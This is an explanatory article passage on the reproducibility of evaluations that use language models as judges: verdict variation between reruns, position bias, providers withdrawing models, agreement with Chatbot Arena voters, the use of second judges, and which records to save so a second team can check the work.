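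Providers also withdraw models, sometimes during a study. *Pinned and Still Unstable* was meant to compare two versions of Gemini Pro as judges, but the older one became unavailable on Google's cloud platform before the researchers could do so.

If a provider stops offering an open model, researchers can switch to another company's copy, which they can't do with a closed model. When Zarei and colleagues wanted to repeat some of their judging with DeepSeek-V3.1, their original provider by then offered it only on a dedicated server, so they used a different provider's copy. On the same 50 articles, swapping the order of the summaries changed the winner in 31 to 33% of pairs, compared with 33% originally.

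### How many verdicts change

*The Coin Flip Judge?* had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare the same two answers to each of 29 questions 50 times at the default temperature of 1. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on that question. The average was 2.9% on 14 of the questions and 23.6% on the other 15, which were mostly coding, writing and reasoning tasks.

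The study concludes that about one verdict in seven would change on a rerun, but this is too low. If a judge departs from its usual verdict 20% of the time, two single runs disagree 32% of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8), because either run could be the unusual one. But the program drew a new answer order for each trial, so position bias may have caused some of the changes. A rerun with the same allocation seed would keep the order fixed and avoid those changes.

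At temperature 0, the average fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, though one question still split evenly. This fits earlier studies cited in *Reliability without Validity*, in which judges repeated more than 95% of their verdicts at temperature 0 but as few as 70% at temperature 1.

The judges in *The Coin Flip Judge?* also scored each answer separately, 50 times, on a scale from 1 to 10. Differences between repeated scores for the same question accounted for 44.7% of the variance. A single score typically varied by about 0.6 points from one run to the next, while the average gap between the two answers was 0.19 points with one judge and 0.36 with the other. Scoring each answer once would therefore give almost no indication of which one the judge rated higher on average.

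Repeatability varies widely between judges. *Pinned and Still Unstable* ran four judges ten times each at temperature 0, with the answers always in the same order. Two runs with Claude Haiku 4.5 disagreed on an average of 0.13% of verdicts on the Arena-Hard benchmark. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the average was 5.2% on Arena-Hard and 9.7% on AlpacaEval. The true rates may be higher, since the platform could have answered some repeated prompts with stored replies.

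A model can also give the same verdict on a rerun but with a different probability. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested five decision models, which return a choice with a probability. It sent 50 pairs of answers to each model twice. Four models made the same choice on every pair and the fifth did so on 96% of them, but only one of the five returned exactly the same probabilities both times. Changes in probability matter most near 50%. In the five repeated runs of Jev in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, every verdict that changed had an average probability between 40% and 60%.

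### Why the win rate moves less

Suppose two runs on the same 500 questions disagree on 25 of them (5%), and each disagreement turns a win for one system into a win for the other. If the changes are equally likely to help either system, they mostly cancel out, and the win rate typically moves by about 1 percentage point (√25 ÷ 500).

The usual standard error for 500 questions, 2.2 points, is too large for judging a rerun because it includes variation from the choice of questions, and a rerun uses the same ones. A 4-point change is within two of these standard errors, but it is four times what the judge's own randomness would typically produce. If the second team sees a change that large, they should suspect that something else has changed, such as the judge's version, the prompt or the allocation seed, whose effect is calculated in an earlier section.

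Experiments show the same cancelling. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ten models each competed against a fixed opponent, and none of them went from winning to losing in any rerun with any judge. Close rankings were less stable. With Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, the set of top three models on Arena-Hard differed in at least half of the comparisons between two runs.

The summary experiment showed the same pattern with noisier judges. GPT-5-mini and GPT-OSS-120b changed 11 to 15% of their verdicts between identical runs, but the share of pairs where swapping the summaries changed the winner moved by only 3 to 6 percentage points.

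### Five judges and 4,000 human votes

In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim tested whether a conclusion holds when the judge changes. They took 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons from 2025, covering nine systems, in which a visitor had voted for one of two answers. Five judge models then compared the same answers in both orders. A system won if the judge picked it both times, and anything else counted as a tie. To measure repeatability, they had each judge do 500 of the comparisons two more times.

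The table shows how often each judge gave the same result in all three runs, and how well its ranking of the nine systems matched the voters' ranking. The rank correlation, Kendall's tau, is the share of the 36 system pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

| Judge | Same result in all three runs | Rank correlation with voters | Pairs in the opposite order |
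|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94% | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 87% | 0.67 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | 0.67 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 81% | 0.17 | 15 |

Han and Kim predicted a median correlation above 0.8, but it was 0.67. An evaluator using GPT-6 Luna would have published a very different ranking from one using Claude Haiku 4.5.

Collecting more verdicts from the same judge wouldn't have solved this. On 23 pairs of systems, the voters' split was at least 10 points away from even. On 16 of these, GPT-6 Luna didn't reliably reach the voters' conclusion at any sample size the researchers could test, up to 100 verdicts per pair. More verdicts average out a judge's randomness but not its preferences, such as GPT-6 Luna favoring Anthropic's systems much more than voters did. GPT-6 Luna also ran with its reasoning turned off, so its poor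 match with voters may be due to that setting rather than to the model.

None of this shows that the voters were right. Each comparison had a single vote, and a visitor may prefer an attractive answer to a correct one. The two larger Claude models matched the voters less well than Claude Haiku 4.5 did, which could mean that accuracy affected their choices more, but the study didn't test that.

Swapping the answers gives better evidence that a perfectly repeatable judge can be wrong. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave the same result on every repeated comparison, but its verdict changed on 14% of the 4,000 comparisons when the answers changed places. Both verdicts can't be right, so it was wrong in at least one order on more than 500 comparisons, whatever the voters thought, and a rerun would have repeated those errors.

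### Does a second judge settle it?

Evaluators often check a result by repeating the evaluation with a judge from another company. Han and Kim tried this with their three cheaper judges, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, on the 23 pairs of systems where voters had a statistically significant preference. When one judge found a significant difference, it agreed with the voters 80% of the time on average, and this rose to 90% when two judges found the same significant difference.

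Requiring a second judge to agree helped only by removing GPT-6 Luna's mistakes. Alone, Luna reached 14 significant conclusions, seven of which matched the voters. Requiring agreement left eight, seven of which matched, but 15 of the 23 pairs had no conclusion. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each matched the voters on 22 pairs and disagreed with them on the same remaining pair, so requiring these two judges to agree changed nothing.

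A second judge can expose an unreliable one, but two judges can agree on the same mistake. Without human votes, an evaluator can't tell from agreement alone whether the judges are correct. A small set of human verdicts on the actual task would help more than a third or fourth judge.

*Pinned and Still Unstable* also found that changing the judge affected the results more than rerunning the same judge. The study listed 15 pairs of models in which one was expected to beat the other, for example because it was newer. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, 12 of these expectations held in all ten runs, but only eight held in every run with every judge.

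### A frozen plan with two changes

Before requesting any of the verdicts behind these results, Han and Kim fixed the prompt, the sample, the rule for combining the two orders, the hypotheses and the analysis code, and recorded their hashes. They then made two changes and disclosed both.

First, they dropped a sixth judge, an open model from a fourth organisation. They say this was because they had not opened an account to run it, but they had already seen the results of the three Claude judges. The omission can't have changed the main result. Even if the sixth judge had matched the voters' ranking perfectly, the median correlation would have risen only to 0.78, below the predicted 0.8. But the omission could have changed the results for pairs of judges, which depend heavily on GPT-6 Luna.

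Second, they changed how the five judges' majority vote treats ties and missing verdicts. The original rule required a valid verdict from every judge, while the new one ignores ties and missing verdicts and counts the rest. No hypothesis depended on this vote.

A hash lets readers see whether researchers changed their plan, though it doesn't prevent changes. Readers can then work out, as here, whether a change could have affected the conclusion.

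### What to save

A second team can check most of an evaluation if the first team saves eight things. The examples are invented.

| Record | Example | What a second team can check |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes of the question and answer files | answers_x: 4be1… | Whether they are working with the same texts |
| Allocation seed and code version | 123, version 1.4 | Whether the program rebuilds the same key |
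| Key | tax-017: A = Y, B = X | Which system each verdict refers to, even if the program no longer runs |
| Exact prompts | The full text sent for tax-017 | Whether the answers were complete, in the recorded order and free of system names |
| Judge identifier and settings | Dated model version, temperature 0, limit of 1,024 tokens | Whether a rerun uses the same judge in the same way |
| Dates and times | 2 December 2026, 14:10 to 14:35 UTC | Whether the provider changed the model during or after the run |
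| Raw replies and verdicts | tax-017: "VERDICT: B" | Whether the program read the replies correctly, and whether another rule for ties changes the result |
| Exclusions, with reasons | tax-044: no reply after three tries | Whether the missing questions could have favoured one system |

The settings should include the reasoning level and the maximum reply length. In a trial run, Han and Kim found that a limit of 300 tokens cut off some replies, so they raised it before freezing the plan. The model identifier should be the version the provider reports with each reply, since the name in the request may be an alias.

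A program can enforce some of this. The medical-notes study kept a file listing the exact model and provider for each job, and its program blocked model calls for any job not in the file. Each run's log also recorded any code changes that the researchers had not yet saved as a new version, which a version number alone would not show.

Once a provider withdraws the judge, the saved verdicts are much more useful than the seed. A second team can use the seed, the program and the question list to work out that X was label B on question tax-017, but they can't recover the judge's verdict. If they also have the saved verdicts and the key, they can recalculate the win rate, count wins by slot, try another rule for ties and repeat the significance test without calling any model.

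Han and Kim released all their verdicts because the companies may retire the five judges. They published an identifier for each comparison instead of the visitors' questions and the systems' answers, which are in the original Chatbot Arena data. All the judging cost about $157, so even a small team could afford to collect extra verdicts.

Once a judge model is withdrawn, saved verdicts can't show how it would have judged a new question or the same answers in the other order. Evaluators who may later need a flip rate or a measure of repeatability should therefore collect some swapped and repeated verdicts while the judge is still available.
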